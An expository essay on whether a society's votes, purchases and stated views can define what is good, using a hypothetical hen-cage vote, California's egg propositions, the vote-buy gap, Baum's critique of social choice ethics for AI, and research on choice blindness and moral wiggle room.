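# Can a society's aggregate choices define what is good?

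## What it would mean for a society's choices to define the good

A theory of the good explains what makes some actions, practices or states of affairs better than others. Many theories are based on something that no human being chooses, such as how much suffering an action causes or what a god commands. Others are based on human choice, including the theory that the good is whatever a society as a whole chooses or would choose.

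The idea that a society's choices define the good is related to moral relativism, the view that moral truth depends on the standards of a group. Herodotus and the sophist Protagoras both seem to have endorsed some form of relativism, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), it became a prominent topic only in the twentieth century, largely through anthropologists. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that there is no way of showing one culture's values to be better than another's. Since the Marquis de Condorcet's work on voting in 1785, economists and political theorists have studied the related problem of how a group combines its members' choices, preferences or judgments into a single ranking or decision, called an aggregate choice.

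In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, several egg farms keep 40,000 hens in wire cages too small for a bird to open its wings. Nobody disputes that the hens suffer or that the cages make eggs cheap. The council must decide whether to ban the cages. Of the adults, 600 favour a ban and 400 oppose it.

### The constitutive, evidential and procedural claims

Suppose the town votes and the ban passes, 600 to 400. Someone who concludes that the ban is good, or at least that the matter is closed, could be relying on any of these:

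- the constitutive claim: the ban is good because the town chose it, and nothing further makes it good;
- the evidential claim: the town's choice is a sign that the ban is good, but something else (the hens' suffering, perhaps) fixes whether it is;
- the procedural claim: a vote is a fair or legitimate way to settle what to do about the cages, whether or not the ban is right.

Under the evidential claim, the town could have made a mistake, just as a usually reliable witness can. It could also have made one under the procedural claim, but the ban would stand anyway. Only the constitutive claim rules out a mistake. If 101 supporters had voted the other way, keeping the cages would have been good, even though nothing about the hens or the cages would have been different.

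People easily move from one of these claims to another, but arguments for one do not establish the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the best-known formal argument for the fairness of majority voting. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must accept every possible combination of votes, treat all voters alike, and treat both options alike. The fourth condition is that when voters move towards an option, the result never moves away from it, and a tie breaks in its favour. These conditions concern only how the rule handles voters and options, so the theorem supports the procedural claim but does not show that the majority chose well.

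Condorcet's jury theorem bears on the evidential claim. If each voter is more likely than not to judge a question correctly, and the voters judge independently, then the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. But if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a large majority is almost certain to be wrong. Independence matters as much, because when everyone copies a few opinion leaders, the majority is no more reliable than a small number of independent people. A thousand neighbours who grew up beside the same farms probably do not form independent judgments about cages.

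Condorcet's theorem cannot support the constitutive claim, because it requires a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. If the vote itself makes the ban good, there is no earlier fact for voters to be right or wrong about.

### Approving of a thing and its being good

The claim that a society's choices define the good depends on a link between two uses of the word "morality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* defines descriptive morality as a code of conduct that a society, group or individual actually puts forward or accepts. Normative morality is a code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions; more loosely, it is the code people ought to follow.

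"This society approves of X" and "X is good" look like different statements, mainly because a person can accept the first without taking on any view about how to behave. A vegetarian and a cage salesman visiting a town can read the same survey and agree that the town disapproves of cages, and neither has to accept the town's code to do so. But if the salesman also agrees that cages are wrong and goes on selling them, he is doing something that he himself counts as wrong.

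They also look different from inside the town. A resident can know the result of the vote and still wonder whether the ban is good, and the 400 who lost can disagree with the ban without having misread the count. The philosopher G. E. Moore made this kind of doubt famous with his open-question argument, which says that we can grant that something is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. The same seems to hold if we grant that the town chose it. Some theories of ethics still build on the argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy*, while other philosophers dismiss it as a crude fallacy. One reason for caution is that two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. Before anyone knew that water was H₂O, people could sensibly have asked whether it was. So a defender of the constitutive claim need not hold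 that "good" means "chosen by society", only that being chosen is what goodness turns out to be. That claim still needs an argument, which the survey does not provide.

Some relativists deny that the normative use refers to anything, and hold that the only moralities are the ones societies or individuals actually have. Critics answer that "cages are wrong for people who accept this town's code" is then only a description, and even the cage salesman could agree with it. Relativists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism, that a member of the group who says "wrong for us" to another member is telling that person what to do. That seems right when both people already accept the code, but it is much less of an answer to a dissident who rejects the code's basic standards and wants to know why they bind anyone.

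### Actual and idealised choice

"Chooses or would choose" covers two theories. The first defines the good by actual choice, which is what the town's residents now want, say or do. The second uses idealised choice, which is what they would choose if they were informed, consistent and impartial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on defining morality draws a similar distinction between what people regard as food and what they would regard as food if they were rational and knew all the facts.

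In the town, the actual vote and the idealised vote could easily differ. Perhaps 150 opponents of the ban have never been inside a shed and would change sides after a morning in one, which would bring the vote to 750 against 250. Or perhaps 150 supporters would change sides on learning how higher egg prices would hurt the poorest households, and the ban would fall, 450 to 550. A theory that idealises choices can therefore treat the town's actual vote as a mistake. But nobody can simply count idealised choices. Someone has to decide what information and how much impartiality to assume, and those decisions can determine the result.

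The sociologist William Graham Sumner, the anthropologist Ruth Benedict and the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Jesse Prinz all tie morality to the codes, agreements or feelings that people actually have, though a tradition is not quite a choice and none of them rests the case on a vote. David Copp instead ties morality to the code a society would be rationally required to select. G. E. Moore denied that rightness is the same thing as anyone's approval, and the economist Tyler Cowen denies that what people want is enough to define the good. Robin Hanson, also an economist, disagrees with Cowen in *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*.

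### What any version has to specify

"What society chooses" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to determine it. Baum (2020) made this point in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, against proposals to have AI systems follow the aggregate ethical views of society. Baum argued that there are many aggregate views rather than one, and that which one emerges depends on decisions about standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what they are) and aggregation (how to combine them). These decisions arise whenever people try to derive a group's choice from its members' views, whether or not AI is involved. Anyone who uses the result to define the good must also decide what to do when one person's choices conflict, and explain why the result should count as good.

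If a society's choices define the good, someone must first decide whose choices count. The figure of 1,000 leaves out the town's children, and Baum notes that about a quarter of all human beings are under 15. It also leaves out people in the next city who eat the eggs, everyone not yet born, and the hens, who outnumber the adults forty to one. Hens cannot fill in a survey, so giving them a say would mean appointing people to speak for them. But leaving them out is also a decision, and very likely the one that most affects the result. The town is not an obvious unit either. Its residents also belong to churches, families and a nation, whose codes may disagree about animals, and there is no neutral way to determine which group's choices define the good.

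Membership can also change, sometimes by force. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, gives the extreme case of someone who kills everybody with rival values, so that the survivors' values become society's values. In the town, a milder method would be enough. If the farm owners drove out 300 supporters of the ban, the remaining adults would favour the cages by 400 to 300. A constitutive claim about whoever lives there now would then imply that the cages are good.

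A preference is a comparative evaluation that belongs to someone, as when a resident prefers a ban to no ban. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes this from the impersonal statement that a ban is better than no ban. Anyone who claims that a society's choices define what is good has to explain how the first makes the second true. Somebody also has to record the choices. A preference that an observer infers from what a person chooses, rather than from what the person says, is called a revealed preference. If a shopper passes over the free-range eggs and takes the cheaper box, the observer infers that she prefers the cheaper box. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without any reference to mental states, but most economists have not gone that far.

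How the town's choices are recorded can reverse the result. Suppose that all 400 opponents of the ban buy eggs from caged hens, and so do 300 of its 600 supporters. A ballot would show a majority of 600 for the ban, but the shop's records would show 700 people buying the eggs it would forbid.

Those 300 shoppers appear to have a moral contradiction, which is a conflict between one person's moral judgments, or between those judgments and what the person does. The ban wins 600 to 400 if we count their votes, but loses 300 to 700 if we count their purchases and 300 to 400 if we leave them out. We could also ask them to reconsider. They may not be inconsistent, though. A shopper can buy the eggs and vote for the ban without conflict if she believes that her own boycott would spare no hens while a ban would spare all of them.

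Consistency matters because most ways of combining choices start from each person's transitive ranking. A ranking is transitive if, whenever A is above B and B is above C, A is also above C. If a resident prefers banning caged eggs to taxing them, and taxing them to doing nothing, she must also prefer the ban to doing nothing for her ranking to be transitive. If she prefers doing nothing to the ban, her ranking is circular, and she will prefer another option to whichever one the council picks.

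An aggregation rule then combines many people's inputs into one result. Majority vote, for example, turns 600 ballots for the ban and 400 against into a ban. Even for only three voters and two options, with ties allowed, there are 6,561 possible rules, most of them absurd. Several sensible rules give different results on the cages. If the town requires a two-thirds majority to change its laws, 600 votes are too few and the cages stay. The town might also weight votes by what each person stands to gain or lose. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, whose result appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice, showed that weights in proportion to those stakes produce the largest total benefit. If the typical opponent of the ban, with a job or a food bill to worry about, has twice as much at stake as the typical supporter, the weighted vote is 800 to 600 for keeping the cages.

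The Pareto principle, a condition on aggregation rules that seems hard to dispute, requires a society's ranking to put A above B if everyone prefers A to B. If all 1,000 adults in the town prefer larger cages to the present ones, the town's ranking must put larger cages above the present ones. But a unanimous preference can rest on error. In a standard example, two men both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. The principle also counts only the preferences of those with standing, which here excludes the caged animals, so if all the adults preferred smaller cages, the town's ranking would have to favor smaller cages.

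Baum finds a tension between two common reasons for calling a society's aggregate choice good. One is the procedural claim that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The other is the evidential claim that crowds tend to reach better results than individuals. Anyone who makes the evidential claim has already accepted a measure of "better" that does not come from the crowd, because otherwise the claim would mean only that the crowd does well by its own standard.

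The constitutive claim allows no measure of the good outside society's choices, so its defenders cannot easily justify the earlier decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation. Baum points out that nobody can settle these decisions by appeal to society's aggregate values, because the decisions determine what those values are. A town can vote on who may vote, but someone must first decide who takes part in that vote; women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. A defender could choose the electorate and the counting rule because they are fair, but then fairness is a good that the town's choice did not create. Or the defender could accept that each electorate and each rule yields its own good. The ban on cages would then be good by simple majority and bad by weighted vote, with no basis for choosing one verdict over the other as the town's.

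## Votes, purchases, habits and stated views as records of what a society chooses

In the hypothetical town, a majority voted to ban cages and a majority bought eggs from caged hens. Californians have done this twice. In November 2008, 63.5% of the state's voters passed Proposition 2, which barred farmers from keeping hens in enclosures where they could not turn around or stretch their limbs. Before the vote, less than 10% of California's egg sales were cage-free or organic (Malone 2016). The "vote-buy gap" is economists' term for the difference between the share of voters who support a ban and the share of purchases that already comply with it. If voters and shoppers were the same people and bought similar numbers of eggs, at least 53 in every 100 voted against something they were buying.

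Proposition 2 is an imperfect test because it applied only to farmers in California, so someone could have voted for it and expected to keep buying caged eggs from other states. Proposition 12, which passed with about 63% of the vote in 2018, removed that option by requiring all eggs sold in California to come from cage-free hens by 2022. Before the vote, the state also sent each voter a guide with a headline saying that prices would probably rise.

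Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, estimates that 25% of the eggs sold in California in 2018 were cage-free. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, put the share at 14% or 15%, also using Nielsen's supermarket sales records for that year. The estimate depends on how researchers classify the products and combine sales from different shops. The gap between votes and purchases is large on either estimate, at 38 percentage points on Woolley's figures and an average of 47 across the voting precincts that Vukina and colleagues studied.

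Votes and purchases also affect each other. Lusk (2010) found that demand for cage-free eggs in San Francisco and Oakland rose by 180% in the months before California's 2008 vote on cages, partly in response to articles about the measure. In Dallas, which had no such vote, demand barely changed. Inferring Californians' preferences from their purchases would therefore have given different results early in the campaign and by election day.

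The gap between votes and purchases also appears on issues unrelated to hens. In 1976 Michigan's voters decided by 64% to 36% to require refundable deposits on beer and soft-drink containers. Vukina and colleagues note that returnable containers then made up less than 15% of beer purchases and less than 25% of soft-drink purchases. But some surveys have found little or no gap. Swedish consumers, for example, were about as willing to avoid genetically modified food themselves as to have it banned.

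### Testing the explanations

The gap between votes and purchases could be an illusion if, as Norwood (2012) suggested in *The private provision of animal-friendly eggs and pork*, the people who vote in referendums differ from the people who shop for groceries. A vegan buys no eggs but can vote against cages. Bovay and Sumner (2013) pointed out that nearly all voters eat eggs, so vegans cannot explain much of the gap. Still, neither election returns nor supermarket data show both how a person voted and what that person bought.

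In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) had the same people shop and vote, with real food and real money. Each participant first chose a cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive cookie made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. Participants then voted in groups of about five or about fifty on whether to ban the caged-egg cookie for their own group. If the ban passed, everyone in the group chose again from the remaining options. In the control condition, about 80% of the people who had chosen the caged-egg cookie voted to ban it, so a difference between voters and shoppers cannot explain the gap between votes and purchases.

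Perhaps the shoppers did not know what they were buying. When Lusk, in *Why don't people vote like they shop?*, asked members of the public about the 2008 vote, 59% of those who gave a usable answer blamed a lack of information and 29% blamed the price of cage-free eggs. To test the information explanation, the experimenters gave some participants clearer information about which snacks contained which eggs. The results gave it some support. But Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* that even with clear information, the share of people voting for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share of purchased snacks made with cage-free eggs.

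The 80% comes from the control condition, where the origin of the eggs was less prominent. Some of those participants may not have noticed which eggs they had chosen, so it would be a mistake to assume they all knowingly voted against their own purchase.

Comparing groups of five with groups of fifty tested two further explanations for the gap between votes and purchases. The public-good explanation is that people vote for a ban because it affects many more animals than their own purchase does. The expressive-voting explanation is that people use a vote to express their values when it is unlikely to decide the result, and so unlikely to affect them. Both imply a larger gap in the groups of fifty, where a ban covers more purchases and one vote matters less, but Paul and colleagues found a larger gap in the groups of five.

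That left inconsistent preferences, meaning people are more public-minded when they vote and more selfish when they shop. The experiment did not confirm this explanation, which is what remains if all the others fail. An earlier version of the work, Paul's *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, found no strong support for any of the explanations tested.

Depending on the condition, between 22% and 43% of participants who had bought a cookie before the ban bought nothing after it. Some people evidently liked the cheap cookie, could no longer buy it after the vote, and did not think the better cookie was worth the money. An observer could not have learned how many such people there were from either the first purchases or the vote.

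### How free riding could explain the gap

Many economists still favour the public-good explanation, because it shows how one consistent person could buy caged eggs and vote against them. Vukina and colleagues set it out in a simple model that fits the town well. Suppose 700 residents each buy a box of caged eggs, and a cage-free box costs $1 more. One of them dislikes the cages, and every caged box that anyone in town buys bothers her as much as losing one cent.

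If she alone switches, she pays $1 more and the number of boxes of caged eggs falls from 700 to 699. That reduction is worth only a cent to her, so she is better off buying the caged eggs. Under a ban she also pays $1 more, but the number falls to zero, which is worth $7 to her, so she votes for the ban. She chooses differently with the same values because her purchase changes only one box, while the ban changes all 700. Economists call her behaviour in the shop free riding, because she would like everyone to pay for better conditions but is better off not paying, whatever the others do.

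In general, let *d* be the extra price of a cage-free box, *N* the number of other people buying caged eggs, and λ the amount a given person would pay to prevent one caged box. She buys cage-free eggs only if λ is greater than *d*. She supports a ban if λ × (*N* + 1) is greater than *d*, or equivalently, if λ is greater than *d* / (*N* + 1). Everyone whose λ lies between those two thresholds buys caged eggs and votes to ban them. In the town, the thresholds are about a seventh of a cent and a dollar.

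As *N* grows, the lower threshold falls and the gap widens. In a state with millions of egg buyers the threshold is practically zero, so under the model everyone who minds the cages at all votes for the ban. That seems too simple, since some people presumably care a little about hens but more about their grocery bills. Vukina and colleagues compared 18,837 California precincts and found, as the model implies, a larger gap where cage-free eggs cost more relative to caged ones. But most other explanations would also imply this, because fewer people buy cage-free eggs where they are expensive, whatever the reasons for their votes. The researchers could not test whether the gap grows with the size of the electorate, because the whole state voted on a single measure.

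Woolley used the same reasoning to estimate in dollars how much Californians valued Proposition 12. Woolley first estimated from supermarket sales how much more people would pay for cage-free eggs when shopping for themselves. The median was 11 cents a dozen, far below the average premium of $1.06. At about 24 dozen eggs a year, 11 cents a dozen comes to roughly $2.60. Woolley then compared votes across 19,061 precincts where the ban would raise egg bills by different amounts. If one knows how much a higher cost lowers support, one can estimate how much the ban was worth to the people who voted for it.

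The median voter's total came to about $20 a year. Subtracting the private $2.60 leaves about $17, which Woolley attributes to better conditions for all the hens whose eggs Californians eat, a benefit that no single purchase can secure. As a check, the model implies that 64% of Californians would gain more from the ban than it cost them, close to the actual vote.

Woolley's figures also suggest that fewer people voted against their own purchases than one might expect from the experiment. If everyone who bought cage-free or other higher-welfare eggs voted for Proposition 12, then about 47% of the people who bought caged eggs voted for it too, compared with 80% in the experiment. Much of the difference may be due to the stakes, since a buyer of caged eggs could expect the ban to cost about $25 a year, while the participants were giving up one cheap cookie.

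### Whether free riding removes the contradiction

Free riding completely removes the contradiction for the resident who values avoiding each caged box at a cent. Woolley's $17 estimate cannot show how many real voters resemble her, because it treats any value that people's votes reveal beyond their purchases as public benefit. Woolley assumes that each person has one stable set of preferences, and does not claim to know whether altruism, the satisfaction of doing the right thing or something else explains the figure. Californians could have produced the same sales and votes if they had instead been selfish when shopping and public-minded when voting. Woolley also acknowledges that if some people voted for the ban partly to express their values, $17 is an upper limit on what they would pay for the hens' sake.

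The experiment's small-group result is evidence against free riding. A ban prevents at most five purchases of a caged-egg cookie in a group of five, and up to fifty in a group of fifty. If participants had voted for the sake of the hens, those in the larger group should have had more reason to support a ban. A defender of the public-good explanation can reply that even fifty cookies use only a few eggs, so neither ban would make much difference to hens, whereas Proposition 12 affected 15 to 20 million hens a year. That is a fair reason not to generalize from the experiment to Proposition 12. But if so little was at stake for the hens, free riding cannot explain why 80% of the caged-egg buyers voted for the ban. They must have had another motive, perhaps a sense that a group ought to have a decent rule, or a wish to fit in. Vukina and colleagues note some evidence in the experiment that people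 conform when they learn how others behave.

The same result is also evidence against dismissing the votes as empty gestures. Participants voted to take away the snack they had just chosen, even though one vote in a group of five has a reasonable chance of deciding the outcome. This makes Woolley's reading of the California vote somewhat more credible, since expressive voting is the main objection to it.

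Hardly any of the people Lusk surveyed mentioned free riding as an explanation. This is only weak evidence against it, because people can act on reasons they would not think to put into words. Free riding probably explains part of what happened in California, but that does not show that everyone who bought caged eggs and voted against them was consistent.

### Whose choices the records include

Ballots and sales records cover different groups of people. An election counts each adult citizen who votes, and counts them only once. A shop's records count anyone who buys something, including tourists and teenagers, and count a person four times if they buy four boxes. Whoever picks one of these records has therefore already partly made the decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation that Baum says must come first.

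The 2018 vote shows how much it can matter whose interests are counted. Woolley's estimates cover only registered voters, and adults who do not register tend to be younger and poorer. People in other states had no vote either, although Proposition 12 might raise their egg prices or encourage their own legislatures to copy it. The estimates also leave out the hens. Woolley points out that even a modest improvement for each of 15 to 20 million hens could outweigh all the effects on human consumers.

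Children are the most familiar example of an excluded group, usually because they are thought to lack the capacity to make reasoned judgments. Baum thinks excluding them may do little harm to their material interests, because parents care about their children and vote accordingly. But parents may not share their children's moral views. Young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, for example, so a record that leaves them out makes a society look less tolerant than it is.

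Baum also asks whether to include murderers and others whose values nearly everyone finds abhorrent. Someone would have to decide whom to exclude, and ideas about who is mad or unfit have changed a great deal over the centuries. Exclusion is also hard to justify if a society is using its members' choices to find out what is good, because it would have to judge some of those choices bad beforehand.

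Future people cannot vote, and unlike children, they have no parents to vote on their behalf. Some writers accept this, including the economist Stephen Marglin, who took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. But people generally care less about future generations than about themselves, so a record of present choices will tend to favour using up resources now. The Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years, and its future inhabitants could vastly outnumber the people alive today. If each of them had one vote, the present generation would have almost no influence on the result.

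Animals raise the same problem of numbers, and also the question of which animals to count. Sentience seems to decline gradually across the animal kingdom, and Baum describes the research on fish as inconclusive, so any cutoff will be partly arbitrary. Giving animals a smaller vote than humans does not solve the problem of numbers. When the residents' votes were weighted by what they had at stake, the town chose to keep the cages by 800 to 600. Giving each of the 40,000 hens one hundredth of a vote would add 400 votes for the ban and reverse that result. Baum also observes that if humans deserve a larger vote because they are more cognitively sophisticated, then any being more sophisticated than humans should have a larger vote than they do.

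### How the method of measurement changes the answer

Even after settling whose choices count, one can get different answers from the same person depending on the method used. Baum, writing about AI systems that learn their ethics from people, gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car would travel quickly if it learned from her past driving, but slowly, saving fuel, if it asked her how she thinks she ought to drive. Both methods are easy to carry out, and either result could plausibly be called her real view.

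The most extreme example is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which people mark down future gains and losses. At 5% a year, $100 due in 50 years is worth about $9 today. Baum cites a review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue of 41 studies that measured people's discount rates, either by observing their behaviour or by surveying them. The results ranged from -6% to infinity. At -6%, the same $100 is worth more than $2,000 today, and at an infinite rate it is worth nothing. Some of the variation arose because the studies covered different things, such as money and health, but much of it seems to have come from the methods used. A town deciding whether to rebuild its hen sheds, which would cost a lot now and bring benefits over decades, could justify almost any decision by choosing which study to use.

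Stated views and purchases diverge in a more predictable way. Vukina and colleagues describe a comparison by Lai and Yue of what people will pay for eggs in experiments and in shops. The two roughly agreed for organic eggs, but for cage-free and pasture-raised eggs, people paid significantly less in shops than the experiments implied. One possible reason is that people want to look kind when a researcher is watching. Another is free riding, since a shopper may sincerely value better conditions for hens but see little point in being the only one who pays for them. Stated views are distorted further when people conceal their opinions altogether, which a later section covers.

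Habit makes it harder to infer preferences from purchases, because the inference assumes that the buyer compared the options. Several respondents to Lusk's survey said that shoppers do not think about hens when they buy eggs, and one said this of their own shopping. Someone who has picked up the same box every week for ten years may never have compared it with another. Her purchases are poor evidence of what she thinks about cages, even though they are good evidence of what she will buy next week.

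Surveys and sales records cannot show what hens or future people would choose. Researchers can watch what a hen does or scan its brain, but they have to make sweeping assumptions to infer what it would choose. Future people do not exist yet, so researchers cannot observe them. Anyone who appoints proxies for either group must decide who the proxies are and how to find out what they think.

Aggregation involves its own choices, even before the problem of voting cycles, which can make a majority's ranking circular. One is whether a strong conviction should count for more than a weak one. If it should, people who hold a value sacred are a problem, because they refuse to trade it for any amount of anything else. One resident might hold that nobody may ever cage a hen, and another that nobody may ever interfere with a farmer's property. If the strength of a view is measured by what its holder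 would accept in exchange, both views are infinitely strong. To combine them, somebody has to cap the strength of a conviction, and so record each resident as caring less than they say they do.

### Whether any record is the true one

Some reasons for rejecting a record involve no moral judgment. If a shopper misread a label and bought caged eggs thinking they were cage-free, her purchase does not show that she preferred caged eggs. People can agree to disregard it whatever their views on caging hens. The same is true of a miscounted ballot. But correcting such mistakes does not make the records agree. In the cookie experiment, a gap of 15 to 20 points remained among people who had clear information.

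Trusting whichever record best predicts what people will do is not neutral, because an observer still has to decide which behaviour matters. Past purchases may be the best guide to future purchases but a poor guide to votes. In one survey that Vukina and colleagues cite, people's willingness to pay for pesticide-free food did not strongly predict whether they would vote to ban pesticides.

The usual arguments for one record over another rest on a view about which choices deserve respect. People who trust purchases tend to say that a shopper bears the cost of her own decision, whereas a voter can impose costs on others. People who trust votes say that a voter considers what would be best for everyone, whereas a shopper considers what she wants to eat. If Woolley is right, both are sincere, because the shopper is deciding whether to pay $1 more while everyone else carries on as before, and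 the voter is deciding whether everyone should pay it. Whether it is good to keep hens in cages is a separate question. Treating the vote as the answer assumes a moral view, which many people hold, that moral questions are about shared rules and not about private conduct.

A defender of the constitutive claim has a better reply: only the vote is a choice by society, since the purchases are millions of separate choices. This reply depends on what "society" means, so it gives a reason to prefer the ballot without first deciding anything about hens. But it would also exclude the customs that Sumner and Benedict identified with morality, since nobody votes on those. A ballot also records society's choice only between the options that somebody drafted. Californians in 2018 could accept or reject a single package covering hens, pigs and calves, but they could not choose to tax caged eggs instead,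 or to ban cages for hens without also changing the rules for pigs.

Baum mentions a more practical solution, using whichever method of measurement seems likely to give the better result. A government that only wanted a good policy on hens could reasonably do this, but the option isn't open to a defender of the constitutive claim, who has no measure of "better" apart from society's choice.

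## Contradictions within one person and the ways of resolving them

Even if free riding explains part of the gap between votes and purchases, some people's moral judgments may still conflict with their actions or with each other. A shopper who thinks it wrong to buy eggs from caged hens, but buys them anyway, can keep her judgment and admit that she acted badly. Conflicting judgments are harder to resolve. If a resident condemns keeping a dog in a tiny cage but accepts keeping a hen in one, she has to give up one of those judgments, or find a relevant difference between dogs and hens, before anyone can say what she thinks.

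### Conflicts between judgments

To find out how firmly people hold their moral views, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news. The researchers then asked each person to turn back to the first page, read out three of the answers and explain them. By then, a strip of paper carrying the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing different wording underneath that reversed two of the three statements. For example, someone who had agreed that mass surveillance of email ought to be forbidden now found the same rating beside a statement that it ought to be permitted.

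Participants noticed just under half of the reversals, even counting those who claimed afterwards to have sensed something wrong, and 69% of participants missed at least one of the two. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, and agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. Psychologists call this failure to notice a switched answer "choice blindness".

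Many of these opinions were strong. The average unnoticed reversal moved a person's answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and even when the person had chosen 1 or 9, nearly a third of the reversals went unnoticed. People who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

Hall and colleagues resist concluding that the participants had no real opinions or that the survey failed to measure them, because the issues were prominent and the survey was typical. Another possible explanation is that people treat their own written answers as evidence of what they think. The experiments in *Depolarizing American voters* fit this explanation. When the experimenters switched answers with a paper trick that nobody would suspect, participants corrected only 12% of the changes. In another experiment without the trick, where a fault in the survey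 was easier to imagine, participants corrected 41%.

The original opinion may also leave some trace. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), which reports a similar experiment in Argentina, found that people were less confident in the altered answers even when they had not noticed the change. So choice blindness is weak evidence that people hold two opposite convictions at once. It is much better evidence that a survey answer, even an emphatic one backed by reasons, can poorly reflect a settled view.

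Researchers can also produce conflicting answers without any trick, by changing the order or wording of the questions. To see whether philosophical training prevents this, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In the "switch" case, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the "push" case, someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. When the switch case came first, 24% of participants rated the two actions as equally good or bad, compared with 45% when the push case came first.

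Nobody saw the cases in both orders, so the researchers did not observe anyone contradicting themselves. But they assigned the order at random, and their results imply that at least a fifth of the participants would have compared the cases differently in the other order. Philosophers, including those who specialised in ethics and those who said they already had a stable opinion, were about as susceptible to the order as everyone else.

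The wording of a question had an even larger effect. Participants chose between two programmes for dealing with a disease expected to kill 800 people. One would certainly save 200, while the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Across this and a similar scenario about a nuclear accident, 32% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% did when the same options were described by how many would die. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering, but this did not reduce the effect.

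The wording did not have the same effect on the second scenario a person saw as on the first. It should have if some people were reading "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make it reasonable to prefer the certain option under that wording. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of the cases changed which general principles philosophers then endorsed. In the later experiment, however, order made no clear difference to whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing someone as a means to an end as worse than killing someone as a side effect.

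### Conflicts between judgment and conduct

People can avoid seeing that their conduct conflicts with their judgments by not finding out the effects of what they do. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang in which one participant, the "dictator", chose between two payments. Option A gave the dictator $6 and an anonymous stranger $1, while option B gave them $5 each. Seventy-four percent of the dictators chose B.

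Other dictators faced the same choice with some of the information hidden. They knew that A would pay them $6 and B would pay them $5, but the stranger's payments were equally likely to be as before or reversed, with $5 under A and $1 under B. A dictator could find out which by clicking a button, for free. Even so, 44% did not click, and 86% of those took the $6. The researchers use the term "moral wiggle room" for uncertainty that lets people act selfishly without seeming selfish, perhaps even to themselves.

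A dictator who cared only about how the money was divided would always click, because the information is free and might change the right choice. The 74% who shared when they knew the facts must therefore have included people with another motive, such as not wanting to look unfair. Spiekermann also reports a more charitable interpretation, that some people may believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know the other person will otherwise lose out. These people would not be contradicting themselves, because they would be following a less demanding rule. But Spiekermann argues that people ought to find out the facts when doing so is easy, as it is when it takes only a click, and might lead to a better action.

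Later studies have repeatedly found the same behaviour, at widely varying rates. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided learning the consequences of their choices. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Vu reports that the share of altruistic choices fell from 55% when people knew the consequences to 39% when they had to ask. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) gives a similar average of 45% ignorance across 14 studies that used Dana, Weber and Kuang's game, with rates from 16% to 73%. Fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose explicitly whether to look. Some studies, including one in Norway, found no effect.

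Part of this ignorance is probably inattention, but Vu argues that some of it is deliberate. People who clicked were 7 percentage points more likely to choose altruistically than people whom the experimenters informed. If everyone who failed to click had been distracted, those who clicked should have been no more generous than the informed group.

As a rough calculation from those averages, suppose that 60 people in 100 click and 62% of them share, while 55% of all 100 would share if someone told them the facts. The clickers account for about 37 of the 55 sharers. The other 18 must come from the 40 people who did not click, so about 45% of those 40 would have shared if they had known. This assumes that clicking does not itself make people more generous. What we record as these people's preferences will depend on whether we tell them the facts or leave them to ask. The same could be true of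 shoppers who would avoid caged eggs if a photograph of the cages hung above the shelf, but who never look for one. The evidence about animals is limited, though. A 2025 study by Droz and colleagues examined whether eating meat leads people to avoid information about its harms, and Grossman and Hua describe its results as mixed.

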